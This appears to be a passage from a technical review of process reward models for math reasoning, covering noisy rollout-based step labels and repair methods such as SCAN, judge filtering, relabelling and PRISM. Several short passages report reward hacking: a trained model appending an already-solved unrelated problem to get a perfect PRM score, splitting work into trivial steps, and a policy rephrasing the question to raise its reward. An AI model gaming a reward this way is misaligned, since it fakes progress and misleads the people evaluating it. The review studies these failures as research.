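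Showing the judge the correct final answer helped less than voting, with a score of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge relied on the outcome, passing flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong. An answer key can therefore make even a judge's labels depend less on whether a step is correct and more on whether the solution succeeds.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's labels. Single checks matched the researchers' labels on 76% of steps, and the vote matched them on 89%. Comparing against human labels is a better test than comparing against a related model's labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls it circular to use the same family of judges for both the training labels and the evaluation.

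If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right, a vote over sixteen checks would be right about 99% of the time. The actual figure is 89%, so the judge probably gets roughly one step in ten consistently wrong, setting aside any mistakes by the human labellers. More votes would not correct those steps, just as more rollouts don't help when a completer always fails after a valid step.

A model trained against the PRM without strict format rules learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM evaluated that problem instead of the assigned one and gave a perfect score. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many trivial, correct steps.

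## Two attempts to find and repair wrong labels

Judges and theorem provers don't need a completer, but rollouts remain attractive because they require only an answer key. Two groups have therefore kept the rollouts and tried to repair the labels. *SCAN*, by Ding, Shi and colleagues, uses the completer's success rates to correct the labels. Xie and colleagues use a judge to read the rollouts, then let the PRM's predictions override labels that conflict with them.

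### Where the labels put the first error

To see how rollout labels go wrong, Ding and colleagues relabelled the solutions in ProcessBench with four completers: two Qwen math models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two general Llama models (3 and 8 billion). Each completer wrote eight rollouts from every step. The researchers counted the first step from which all eight failed as the error and compared its position with the one human annotators marked.

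A completer *under-estimates* a solution when it places the error too early, usually because it could not finish from a valid step. It *over-estimates* a solution when it places the error too late or finds none, usually because it could repair the mistake until later mistakes prevented it. In the notebook problem, the hard labels over-estimate by one step, and the weak completer that got stuck after the remainder argument under-estimates.

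Ding and colleagues then sorted the solutions by what they call self-confidence, which is the completer's success rate when it starts from the problem alone:

$$SC_\mu(x)=\Pr(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,\ \mu\text{ writes the whole solution})$$

They estimated the completer's self-confidence from sixteen attempts per problem. Under-estimation occurred mostly on problems that the completer seldom solves. Over-estimation depended more on the model. The more capable Qwen model over-estimated mostly on problems it usually solves, while the Llama models' over-estimates were spread more evenly. On problems with high self-confidence, the located error was usually slightly after the true one.

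Raw labels had a noise ratio of 56.2% with the 8B Llama model as the completer and 51.8% with the 7B Qwen model. This ratio appears to be the share of solutions in which the labels put the first error at the wrong step. If so, the labels from both completers were wrong for more than half of the solutions.

### Dividing by the completer's overall success rate

A strong completer gives higher soft labels than a weak one, and Ding and colleagues want the corrected label to be the same for both. They divide the soft label $c_t$ by self-confidence and cap the result at 1:

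$$\hat y_t=\min\!\Big(\frac{c_t}{SC_\mu(x)},\,1\Big)$$

Wei Sun and colleagues compare the same kind of ratio with a threshold, whereas SCAN uses the ratio itself as the training label, but only near the located error. The first step with no successes keeps its label of 0, the two steps before it get the corrected label, and all earlier steps get a 1. Ding and colleagues chose the distance of two by experiment. Using only hard labels or only soft labels gave worse results.

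Suppose, for illustration, that the completer in the notebook problem solves it 80% of the time from scratch. Its soft labels were 0.875, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the first zero is at step 4. Step 1 gets a label of 1, step 2 gets 0.75/0.8 = 0.94, step 3 gets 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, and step 4 stays at 0. A PRM that reproduced these labels would find the faulty expansion at step 3, which the hard labels had missed. But if the first zero had come at step 7, step 3 would have kept a label of 1.

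Because of the cap, the corrected label lies between the soft label and the hard label. If the completer always solves the problem, the division changes nothing and the corrected label equals the soft label. If it solves the problem at most one time in eight, a single success in eight rollouts gives a label of 1, so the result is the hard label.

The correction's weakness is that it uses one number for the whole problem. Ding and colleagues start with a separate factor for each step, the ratio of a perfect labeller's success rate to the completer's, but then approximate every factor by $1/SC_\mu(x)$. This works if the completer falls short of the perfect labeller by the same factor at every step. Suppose instead that it solves a problem 80% of the time by a routine method, but only 10% of the time from a valid first step in a less familiar method, and 60% of the time from a first step with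 a careless slip. Dividing by 0.8 gives corrected labels of 0.125 for the valid step and 0.75 for the wrong one. Dividing every label in a problem by the same number can never reverse their order, so whenever the completer does better from a wrong step than from a valid one, the wrong step's label is still at least as high.

If the completer never finishes the unfamiliar method, the soft label is 0 whatever the divisor. SCAN also leaves every step after the first zero unlabelled.

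#### Choosing which solutions to label

Much of the improvement may come from the choice of data instead. SCAN samples 64 or 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and leaves out problems that the completer seldom solves, where most under-estimation occurs. It adds solutions with the right answer to the training set with every step marked correct, and uses rollouts to label steps only in solutions with a wrong answer.

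SCAN takes little compute. Its full dataset of 197,000 solutions took 374.5 GPU hours, whereas *Beyond the First Error* reports about 23,040 hours for eight rollouts from each of nearly a million steps. The latter used a larger model, however, than the 1.5B one that labelled about half of SCAN's data.

The shortcut also protects valid steps in solutions that end correctly, since failed rollouts cannot affect their labels. But the same model writes both the solutions and the rollouts. If it can start a method but never finish it, that method will appear only in solutions with wrong answers, and its valid steps will be labelled 0. On problems that the model usually solves another way, the PRM would therefore be trained on the unfamiliar method only as an example of a mistake.

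Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect the opposite problem, flawed solutions that reach right answers. Such solutions should be rarer in SCAN's data than in ProcessBench, because SCAN favours problems with high self-confidence, but they still train the PRM to treat wrong steps as correct.

### What the rise from 19.9 to 59.1 measures

The PRM trained on all 197,000 solutions scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, which the abstract describes as a gain of 39.2 points over a baseline of 19.9. The baseline is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model the PRM started from, when prompted to check solutions. The prompted model accepted almost everything, passing 88.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but locating only 6.9% of the errors. Because this comparison doesn't include a PRM trained on uncorrected labels, most of the gain could come from training on step labels of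 any kind.

A closer comparison uses 100,000 solutions whose labels also draw on a 32B reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The PRM scored 52.5 on ProcessBench without SCAN's corrections and 60.8 with them, which is still a substantial gain. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.3%. The version trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by the 1.5B model alone scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K (56.5).

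Ding and colleagues also estimated how much noise their method removes, using ProcessBench as a stand-in because their own training data has no human labels.

| Completer | Noise before SCAN | Noise after SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.8% | 29.4% |

The Qwen model started with less noise and ended with more. This makes sense if SCAN mainly removes under-estimation, by leaving out problems the completer can't solve. The stronger model's errors are more often repairs on problems it solves easily, which SCAN keeps. Ding and colleagues argue that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the problem's difficulty, since a model that is too strong recovers from any prefix. But their filter removes only the problems that are too hard.

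In a sample of 60 errors from ProcessBench, the final PRM also caught more calculation errors (15 of 20) than misunderstandings of a concept or formula (10 of 20) or logical errors (9 of 20). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the pattern is plausible because a completer that continues from a wrong sum usually gets a wrong answer, whereas an unjustified step may not affect the answer.

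### Rejecting rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues examine the content of the rollouts, which SCAN does not. They first target repairs, which *Beyond the First Error* predicts will become a larger source of noise as models learn to reflect on their own work. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each successful rollout and decides whether it succeeded only by revising the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The hard label is then 1 only if at least one success remains.

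This is close to giving repaired rollouts a weight of zero, the correction suggested by off-policy evaluation for a solver that must build on earlier steps. It can only change labels from 1 to 0, so it can't correct the 0 given to a valid step from which every rollout failed.

The hard label also requires a very accurate judge, because one missed repair is enough to accept a wrong step. Take the two steps from the sum of fractions: step A, which is valid and succeeds in 10% of rollouts, and step B, which is wrong and gets repaired in 90%. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge catches 90% of repairs, wrongly rejects 10% of sound successes, and makes its mistakes independently. A rollout from B then counts as a success with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a rollout from A with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With eight rollouts, each step has a 53% chance of being labelled correct. This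 is much better than before, when B was accepted almost every time, but the labels still don't distinguish the two steps. A judge that caught 99% of repairs would reduce B's chance of being labelled correct to 7%.

#### Error rates by completer

Xie and colleagues tested the labels on human-annotated steps from PRM800K, with seven Qwen models as completers. The hard labels' accuracies, given earlier, are within six points of each other, but their F1 scores differ more. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.549, while those from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion had a score of 0.698.

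Accuracy and F1 together show which mistakes each completer makes. If $a$ is the accuracy and $W$ is the share of all steps that are wrong and labelled wrong, then

$$F_1=\frac{2W}{2W+(1-a)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{F_1(1-a)}{2(1-F_1)}$$

The share of steps that are correct and labelled correct is $a-W$. This assumes that F1 measures how well the labels find *wrong* steps. If it measured how well they find correct steps, the scores would mean that the judge had increased the number of correct steps labelled correct, which is impossible because the judge only rejects successes. The table gives both shares as percentages of all steps, calculated from the published scores.

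| Completer | F1 | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | F1 with 7B judge | Caught with judge | Accepted with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1.5B, base | 0.698 | 40 | 26 | 0.731 | 45 | 22 |
| Maths 1.5B, instruct | 0.650 | 31 | 35 | 0.717 | 39 | 30 |
| Maths 7B, base | 0.674 | 37 | 28 | 0.726 | 43 | 24 |
| Maths 7B, instruct | 0.671 | 34 | 32 | 0.729 | 41 | 28 |
| General 7B | 0.521 | 21 | 40 | 0.685 | 35 | 34 |
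| General 14B | 0.551 | 24 | 37 | 0.687 | 35 | 32 |
| General 32B | 0.549 | 22 | 41 | 0.680 | 35 | 31 |

The 32B model accepted far more correct steps than the small mathematical model, but caught only about half as many wrong ones. The general 7B model has almost the same figures as the 32B one, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps general models revisit earlier lines more readily, while mathematical models tend to continue from what they are given.

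The judge helped most where repairs were most common. With the general 7B model, it raised the share of wrong steps caught from 21% to 35%. But it also rejected some correct steps, and its verdicts were less precise than its description as a "high-precision filter" suggests. When it checked labels from the 7B mathematical instruct model, the completer that labelled the training data, only about three in five of the labels it changed had been wrong. A 14B judge changed fewer labels, and about three in four of those had been wrong.

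Part of the judge's benefit may come from its own mathematical ability. The prompt instructs it to decide whether the current step is correct and to look for later revisions as evidence. A judge that can detect a false step can reject it even if the rollout contains no mention of the mistake. It would then be working much like the step-by-step judge in the Qwen team's experiments.

### Letting the PRM overrule its labels

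Xie and colleagues leave false negatives to the training stage. They train a PRM on the judged labels, score every step with it, and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score $r_t$ by more than a threshold δ:

$$y_t^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } |r_t-y_t|>\delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then retrain on the new labels. There are three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first round, if a step has a label of 0 and the PRM scores it 0.8, the label becomes 0.8.

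On 128,000 solutions (about a million steps), the average ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with raw hard labels to 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 after relabelling. The accuracies published for the judge stage imply an average closer to 47. The table compares these results with those of other PRMs on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of errors located and the percentage of correct solutions passed.

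| PRM | Average F1 | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, raw labels | 30.4 | 12.6 / 60.1 | 12.9 / 54.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, with judge | 44.3 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 20.8 / 55.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, relabelled | 57.4 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 |
| SCAN, 197,000 solutions | 59.1 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 37.8 / 53.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
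| Qwen team, filtered labels | 73.5 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 |

On hard problems, SCAN's PRM and the relabelled PRM locate at least as many errors as the human-trained PRM, but they raise false alarms on roughly 40% to 50% of correct solutions, compared with about 13% for the human-trained one. The averages don't show this difference and suggest that both repair methods match human labels. Relabelling was meant to deal with false negatives in particular, yet the share of correct solutions that the PRM passed stayed at about 60% on OlympiadBench through all three stages and rose by about seven points on Omni-MATH. Nearly all of the improvement came from locating more errors.

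Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between their PRM and the Qwen team's largely to the amount of data. They used 128,000 solutions, while the Qwen team used about 1.5 million, and their own scores were still rising as they added data. The amount of data probably explains part of the gap. But the Qwen team's filter also used a 72B judge that could accept a valid step without finishing the solution, which may be why its PRM raises far fewer false alarms.

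In best-of-8 selection with solutions from a 14B model, the repairs raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, scored 75.8%, about the same as the PRM after the repairs.

In one published example, a solution factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the one trained on judged labels 42.6, and the one trained after relabelling 35.8. A second example is better evidence for the judge than for the relabelling. The raw PRM gave a valid conversion from base 3 only 40.3. Xie and colleagues credit iterative training with correcting this, but the PRM trained on judged labels already gave the step 90.6, before any relabelling.

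#### Can relabelling entrench an error?

The rule assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong when the PRM's prediction differs strongly from it. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the judge is applied. But on the PRM800K steps, labels from the same completer and judge matched the human labels only 69.3% of the time.

What happens to the other 31% depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a PRM can't distinguish between the steps in a group of similar, valid steps, so it learns to give each one the group's average label. The table shows how that score changes during relabelling for different initial shares of correct labels.

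| Share first labelled correct | Score after round 1 | Score after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 57% (steps like A) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

In the first row, the PRM scores the steps 0.85. The labels of 1 are close enough to that score to stay, and the labels of 0 rise to 0.85, so the stray errors disappear. In the last row, the PRM scores the steps 0.15, so the wrong labels of 0 stay and the few right labels of 1 fall to 0.15. A completer that finishes 2% of its rollouts from such steps would produce this mix of labels with eight rollouts per step. Within a family, the rule therefore works much like a majority vote, repairing scattered errors but erasing the few right labels that are evidence of a shared one.

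Researchers who work on image classifiers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network trained on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and then resists change. Blending pairs of training images and their labels cut the error on one standard dataset from 11.4% to 7.2% when 4,000 images had human labels. With 500 human-labelled images, the error was still 32.1%, and every training batch had to include a minimum number of them. Xie and colleagues' procedure has no such safeguard, although a developer could add one by mixing in steps from PRM800K.

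*Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) is a closer parallel. It studies a method that replaces suspect labels with the network's predictions. The predictions failed to correct many of the wrong labels, and the errors accumulated.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that a model can still become more accurate than the labels it learned from when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. A routine algebraic step that was mislabelled by chance has many such neighbours, but a step from a method that the completer never finishes may have none, because the most similar steps are wrongly labelled too. The PRM might recognise the method anyway from its earlier training as a language model, which the table above leaves out. This could be one reason why relabelling helped as much as it did.

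Many of the reassuring results about noisy labels concern scattered errors, but a completer's failures do not flip labels at random. Li, Huang and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that each label flips independently with the same probability η. If a step is correct with probability $q$, its average label is then $\eta+(1-2\eta)q$. For η below one half, this average rises with $q$ and equals one half exactly when $q$ does, so a PRM with enough data still learns to rank steps correctly and to separate them at the correct threshold.

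*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested a messier kind of label noise by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in its training data with flawed ones that kept the label "correct". Its PRM, which learns from whole-solution labels, still performed well on ProcessBench. However, the replacements imitate solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the test doesn't cover cases where valid steps of one kind are consistently marked wrong.

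### Keeping the labels on which two completers agree

*Athena* avoids bad corrections by discarding every step on which a weak and a strong completer disagree. The accuracies from its audit, 78.2% and 83.4% for the two completers and 94.1% for the labels they agreed on, show how much the filter discards.

Let $x$ be the share of steps that both completers label correctly and $y$ the share that both get wrong. When two yes-or-no labels differ, exactly one of them is right, so

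$$y=x-(0.782+0.834-1),\qquad \frac{x}{x+y}=0.941$$

This gives $x$ = 0.66 and $y$ = 0.04, so the pair agreed on about 70% of steps. The same calculation gives 90% agreement for the two weak completers and 96% for the two strong ones, but those pairs were wrong together on 16% and 14% of all steps. Pairing a weak completer with a strong one removes most of the shared errors but loses the roughly 30% of steps on which the two disagree.

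In the discarded 30%, the strong completer's label was right about three times in five and the weak one's about twice in five. Usually the strong completer would have succeeded where the weak one failed. If the strong completer's label is right, the step is like A, valid but hard to finish; if the weak one's is right, the step is like B, wrong but easy for a good solver to repair. Both cases produce the same pair of labels, so checking for agreement can't distinguish them. A judge like Xie and colleagues' might, because only the strong completer's successes from B would contain a correction. Combining the two methods would recover some of the steps that Athena drops, but not those from which even the strong completer always fails.

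Shuai Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on 5,000 filtered samples from problems with images and text, using Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters as the completers. It chose answers about as well as a PRM trained on 300,000 unfiltered samples. In best-of-8 selection, the first PRM scored 75.2% on MathVista and 46.4% on WeMath, two tests of mathematical reasoning with images, and the second scored 75.5% and 46.4%. Producing the filtered data took about a forty-fifth as much GPU time.

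The filter accounts for only part of this efficiency. With the same starting model, 5,000 randomly chosen samples gave 73.6% and 45.4%, compared with 74.8% and 46.2% for the filtered ones. These PRMs had already learned from the final answers of 600,000 solutions, so they relied less on the step labels. Adding a third completer to the filter did not significantly improve label accuracy.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) tries to use disagreement between labellers instead of discarding it. One example question is whether switching off one gene in a cell affects another. Several completers and three versions of a judge label each step, and the method takes the majority label. It then measures how much the labellers agree on that step and how much they agree on the twenty steps most similar to it. These two measures sort the steps into four groups, and the training set draws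 on all four as evenly as possible so that easy cases don't crowd out the contested ones.

Chan and colleagues warn that a PRM trained naively on automatic labels will imitate the systematic errors of its labellers. Their measures are good at finding steps that the labellers disagree about. But if all the labellers wrongly reject an unfamiliar solution method, they will agree about the step and its neighbours, and Chan and colleagues' technique will put these labels in its most reliable group. The paper's error bound excludes this case by assuming that a label's reliability score equals its probability of being correct. The labellers are also not fully independent, because every version of the judge sees the correct final answer, which the rollouts also depend on.

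## Whether a trained model inherits the sampler's blind spots

Filtering and relabelling leave some wrong labels in the training data. A PRM starts as a language model with mathematical knowledge, so it may learn to judge steps more accurately than its labels do. It may also reproduce the completer's blind spots, rejecting valid methods that the completer almost never finishes and accepting errors that the completer's rollouts fail to expose.

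### What a PRM learns from unlimited data

Suppose the training data contain many labels for one prefix, with an average of $q$. If the PRM gives the prefix a score of $r$, its average cross-entropy loss and the slope of that loss are

$$\ell(r)=-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r),\qquad \ell'(r)=\frac{r-q}{r(1-r)}$$

The slope is negative when $r$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $r=q$. With unlimited data and capacity, the PRM's scores therefore approach the averages of the soft and hard labels:

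$$r_{\text{soft}}=Q^{\mu},\qquad r_{\text{hard}}=1-(1-Q^{\mu})^{K}$$

Scores learned from soft and hard labels rank prefixes in the same order, but they can differ widely. Li, Huang and colleagues show a solution in which six of the nine steps each had exactly one success in 16 rollouts. If the true success rate is one in sixteen, a PRM would learn a score of 0.06 from soft labels and 0.64 from hard ones, whether or not the steps are valid.

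A PRM can't store a separate score for every prefix. When it can't distinguish the prefixes in a group, it learns the group's average label. Suppose 100 routine valid steps have an average soft label of 0.9, and ten valid steps from an unfamiliar method have an average of 0.1. A PRM that responds only to whether the algebra is sound gives all of them about 0.83, while one that also distinguishes the two methods gives the unfamiliar steps 0.1. A PRM that makes finer distinctions can therefore reproduce the blind spot more faithfully, unless its earlier training on mathematics leads it to group steps by validity.

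### Labels, prefixes and staleness

The completer's limits can reach a trained model by three routes, and running more rollouts from the same completer fixes none of them.

| Route | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A valid step gets a low label because the completer can't finish from it. | A judge, or a completer that knows the method |
| Choice of prefixes | The data contain few or no steps from a method the completer avoids. | Solutions from other generators |
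| Staleness | The policy has learned to finish from a step, but the PRM still scores it by the old completer's success rate. | New rollouts from the current policy |

The choice of prefixes affects what a PRM learns even if every label is right. OmegaPRM stops extending a prefix once all its rollouts fail, so the loss contains no term for the steps that would have come next. The PRM has to score those steps by generalising from others.

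Staleness also depends on how well a model generalises. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critics, which are models that predict the policy's success during reinforcement learning. A discriminative critic outputs a number directly, while a generative one writes its estimate as text. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower than the discriminative critic's on problems like those in training, and less than half as large on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The paper suggests that this better generalisation is why the generative critic kept giving useful feedback as the policy moved away from its starting point.

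### PRISM and plausible wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies PRMs that give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark that tests verdicts on individual steps, the Qwen team's filtered 7B PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Most of the other models in the comparison also leaned toward accepting steps. GenPRM was an exception, accepting only 52% of the correct steps and 26% of the wrong ones.

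They attribute this bias partly to imbalanced data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy training leads to the right probability for each prefix whatever the overall mix. Imbalance matters when the PRM can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. If three-quarters of the steps in an indistinguishable group are correct, the PRM gives every step in the group a score of 0.75, and the incorrect quarter passes too.

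Their remedy, PRISM, starts from Qwen's PRM and trains it on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one correct and one wrong. If the PRM gives them scores of $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the correct step's score and the wrong step's. If they score 0.85 and 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score hard towards 0, whereas this loss widens the gap between the two.

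Human labels in PRM800K supply about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raise the total to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step because it comes too early. They train first on pairs with a large gap in score, then on pairs with a small one.

Two of PRISM's choices could preserve or create blind spots. PRISM drops every pair in which the existing PRM scores the wrong step above the correct one, because such comparisons are too hard to learn from reliably. Those pairs are the clearest examples of the errors a PRM might have inherited. PRISM could also label a valid step as wrong because it comes earlier than it did in the original solution. For example, if a solution calculates two independent areas and adds them, either area can come first, but PRISM could mark the reversed order as wrong.

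On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM did better than the original PRM across a range of thresholds, so a stricter threshold alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Training with cross-entropy on the enlarged data reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%, so the pairwise loss seems to matter.

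The gain did not carry over to ProcessBench. PRISM located more of the errors in OlympiadBench solutions (58.5%, up from 54.6%) but accepted fewer of the fully correct solutions (72.6%, down from 85.5%). Its average F1 over the benchmark's four parts fell from 73.0 to 72.3, although the abstract reports an improvement.

The largest accuracy gains that Agrawal and colleagues report are 33% in best-of-N and 22% in guided decoding, where the PRM ranks partial solutions during a beam search. The MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems. The best-of-N gains were especially large when a Llama model, rather than a Qwen model, wrote the solutions. This is encouraging because an unfamiliar generator is more likely to write steps that the PRM misjudges.

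They also used each PRM to train a 1.5B Qwen model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several solutions to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of problems each trained model solved.

| Test | Trained with Qwen's PRM | Trained with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Minerva Math | 6.3 | 5.9 |
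| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The only large gain is on GSM8K, which is an easy test. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model and a model trained on final answers, so it shows that PRISM was the better of the two rewards but not that either was good.

### A valid method that always scores low

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives steer a policy towards flawed reasoning, while false negatives mainly slow its exploration. They prove a version of this for best-of-N with a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each solution. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong solutions the verifier accepts, and $g$ the share of correct solutions it rejects. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches

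$$\frac{p(1-g)}{p(1-g)+(1-p)f}$$

If the verifier makes only false positives, this limit is below 1, and more samples can't raise it. If it makes only false negatives and accepts at least some correct solutions, the limit is 1. Their theorem covers these two cases separately. The table adds verifiers that make both kinds of error, for a generator that is right half the time.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy with unlimited samples |
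|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 83% |
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row the verifier rejects everything, so the choice is random. The middle rows show that false negatives lower the ceiling whenever the verifier also makes false positives. Real PRMs make both kinds of error.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier has an independent chance of judging each new sample correctly, which isn't true when it has a blind spot. Suppose a problem can be solved only by a method the completer never finished, and the PRM rejects every correct solution but accepts 10% of the wrong ones. If half the generator's solutions are correct, best-of-N accuracy falls from 50% with one sample to 35% with eight and 2% with 64. If one problem in twenty is like this and the PRM rejects no correct solutions on the others, its average false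 negative rate is only 5%, which looks harmless.

When a familiar method also solves the problem, more samples will usually find it, and the claim of Agrawal and colleagues holds for the final answer. Policy training can still drive out the unfamiliar method. They consider training that maximises the PRM's score with a penalty for straying from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

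$$\pi^*(s\mid c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,s)/\lambda}$$

They use this formula to show how an inflated score raises the probability of a wrong step. But the formula depends only on differences in score, so a score that is too low does as much damage as one that is too high. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two valid steps, and the PRM gives the familiar one 0.9 and the unfamiliar one 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the unfamiliar step's probability drops from 50% to under 2%. The policy then seldom writes that step, so recovering it takes many more samples.

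On hard problems, a model often can't reach the right answer even from a valid step. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 334 Omni-MATH problems that a 4B model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model compared its failed solutions with reference solutions to find the first error. Rollouts from the correct prefix just before the error reached the right answer 0.073% of the time, compared with 0.071% for rollouts from the prefix that included the error. Hard labels from eight rollouts would mark each prefix as wrong more than 99% of the time.

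### Stronger and unfamiliar generators

Math-Shepherd is an early test of what happens when the policy improves but the PRM stays the same. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with their PRM as the reward, then chose among 256 solutions per problem from the model before and after this training.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
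|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ORM | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| PRM | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |

On MATH500, the PRM went from 2.2 points ahead of majority voting to 1.2 points behind. Its lead on GSM8K shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Peiyi Wang and colleagues conclude that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. This result fits the staleness route. It isn't clear evidence of a completer's blind spot, because the ORM, whose labels come from final answers without any completer, also fell behind on MATH500.

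PRMs may also be less useful for choosing among solutions from models other than the one that produced their training data. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained PRMs on solutions from a 7B Mistral model and used them to choose among solutions from stronger models. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL as the generator, the gains shrank, and the paper suggests that the reward model might have learned only the weaker model's behaviour. With OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the PRMs still helped, but the paper reports reward hacking, in which solutions earn high scores without being better.

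Xie and colleagues trained their PRMs on solutions by Qwen2.5 models, then used them to choose among eight solutions by other models in the same family. This makes it easier to separate the effects of bad labels from those of unfamiliar solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four tests. A greedy answer is a single solution that the generator produces by always picking the most probable next token.

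| How the answer was chosen | 3B generator | 14B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 59.8 | 72.7 |
| Majority vote | 66.3 | 75.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 60.7 | 71.9 |
| PRM with raw rollout labels | 60.4 | 71.5 |
| The same, with judged labels | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| The same, after relabelling | 65.4 | 75.9 |

With the 14B generator, using either PRM trained on raw rollout labels to choose among eight solutions gave worse results than taking the greedy answer. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from much older models, which could explain its result. That explanation doesn't apply to the other PRM, and changing only its labels raised its accuracy by 3.2 points, so the labels seem to be the main problem there. However, Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores, which may understate the performance of PRMs trained on rollouts if their final score is the most informative.

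A strong completer can also do harm. A strong prover can solve a problem just as well after the question has been restated, so when Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy for a prover's value, the policy learned to open every solution by rephrasing the question. Of the four examples they print, one still gets the right answer, but another calculates $x^2+y^2-z^2+2xy$ as −2 instead of −12 when *x* = −3, *y* = 5 and *z* = −4.

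### Models that do better than their labels

Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that a PRM's size mattered a great deal, even though a 7B completer had supplied the labels. Using a 7B PRM with a 70B generator gave worse results than majority voting, while larger PRMs substantially improved the results of a smaller generator. With more candidate solutions, the accuracy of 70B reward models kept rising, whereas that of 7B ones fell. If a PRM could only copy its labels, its size would hardly matter once it had enough data, so the larger PRMs must have added something from their own knowledge or generalised better from the same data.

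Relabelling gives a second reason to doubt that a trained model inherits all of the sampler's blind spots. It improved the PRM of Xie and colleagues even though the only new information was the PRM's own predictions, and the released Qwen PRM likewise located errors better than its judge did. Averaging out scattered errors would produce gains like these. The results don't show whether the PRMs recovered valid methods that their completers never finished, and no test here isolates such methods.

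A policy can also surpass the model used to compute its rewards, as Setlur and colleagues' policies surpassed their provers. In 16 or 32 attempts, the 2B policy trained with advantage rewards solved some of the hard problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256. It also solved substantially more of these problems than the policy trained on outcomes alone.

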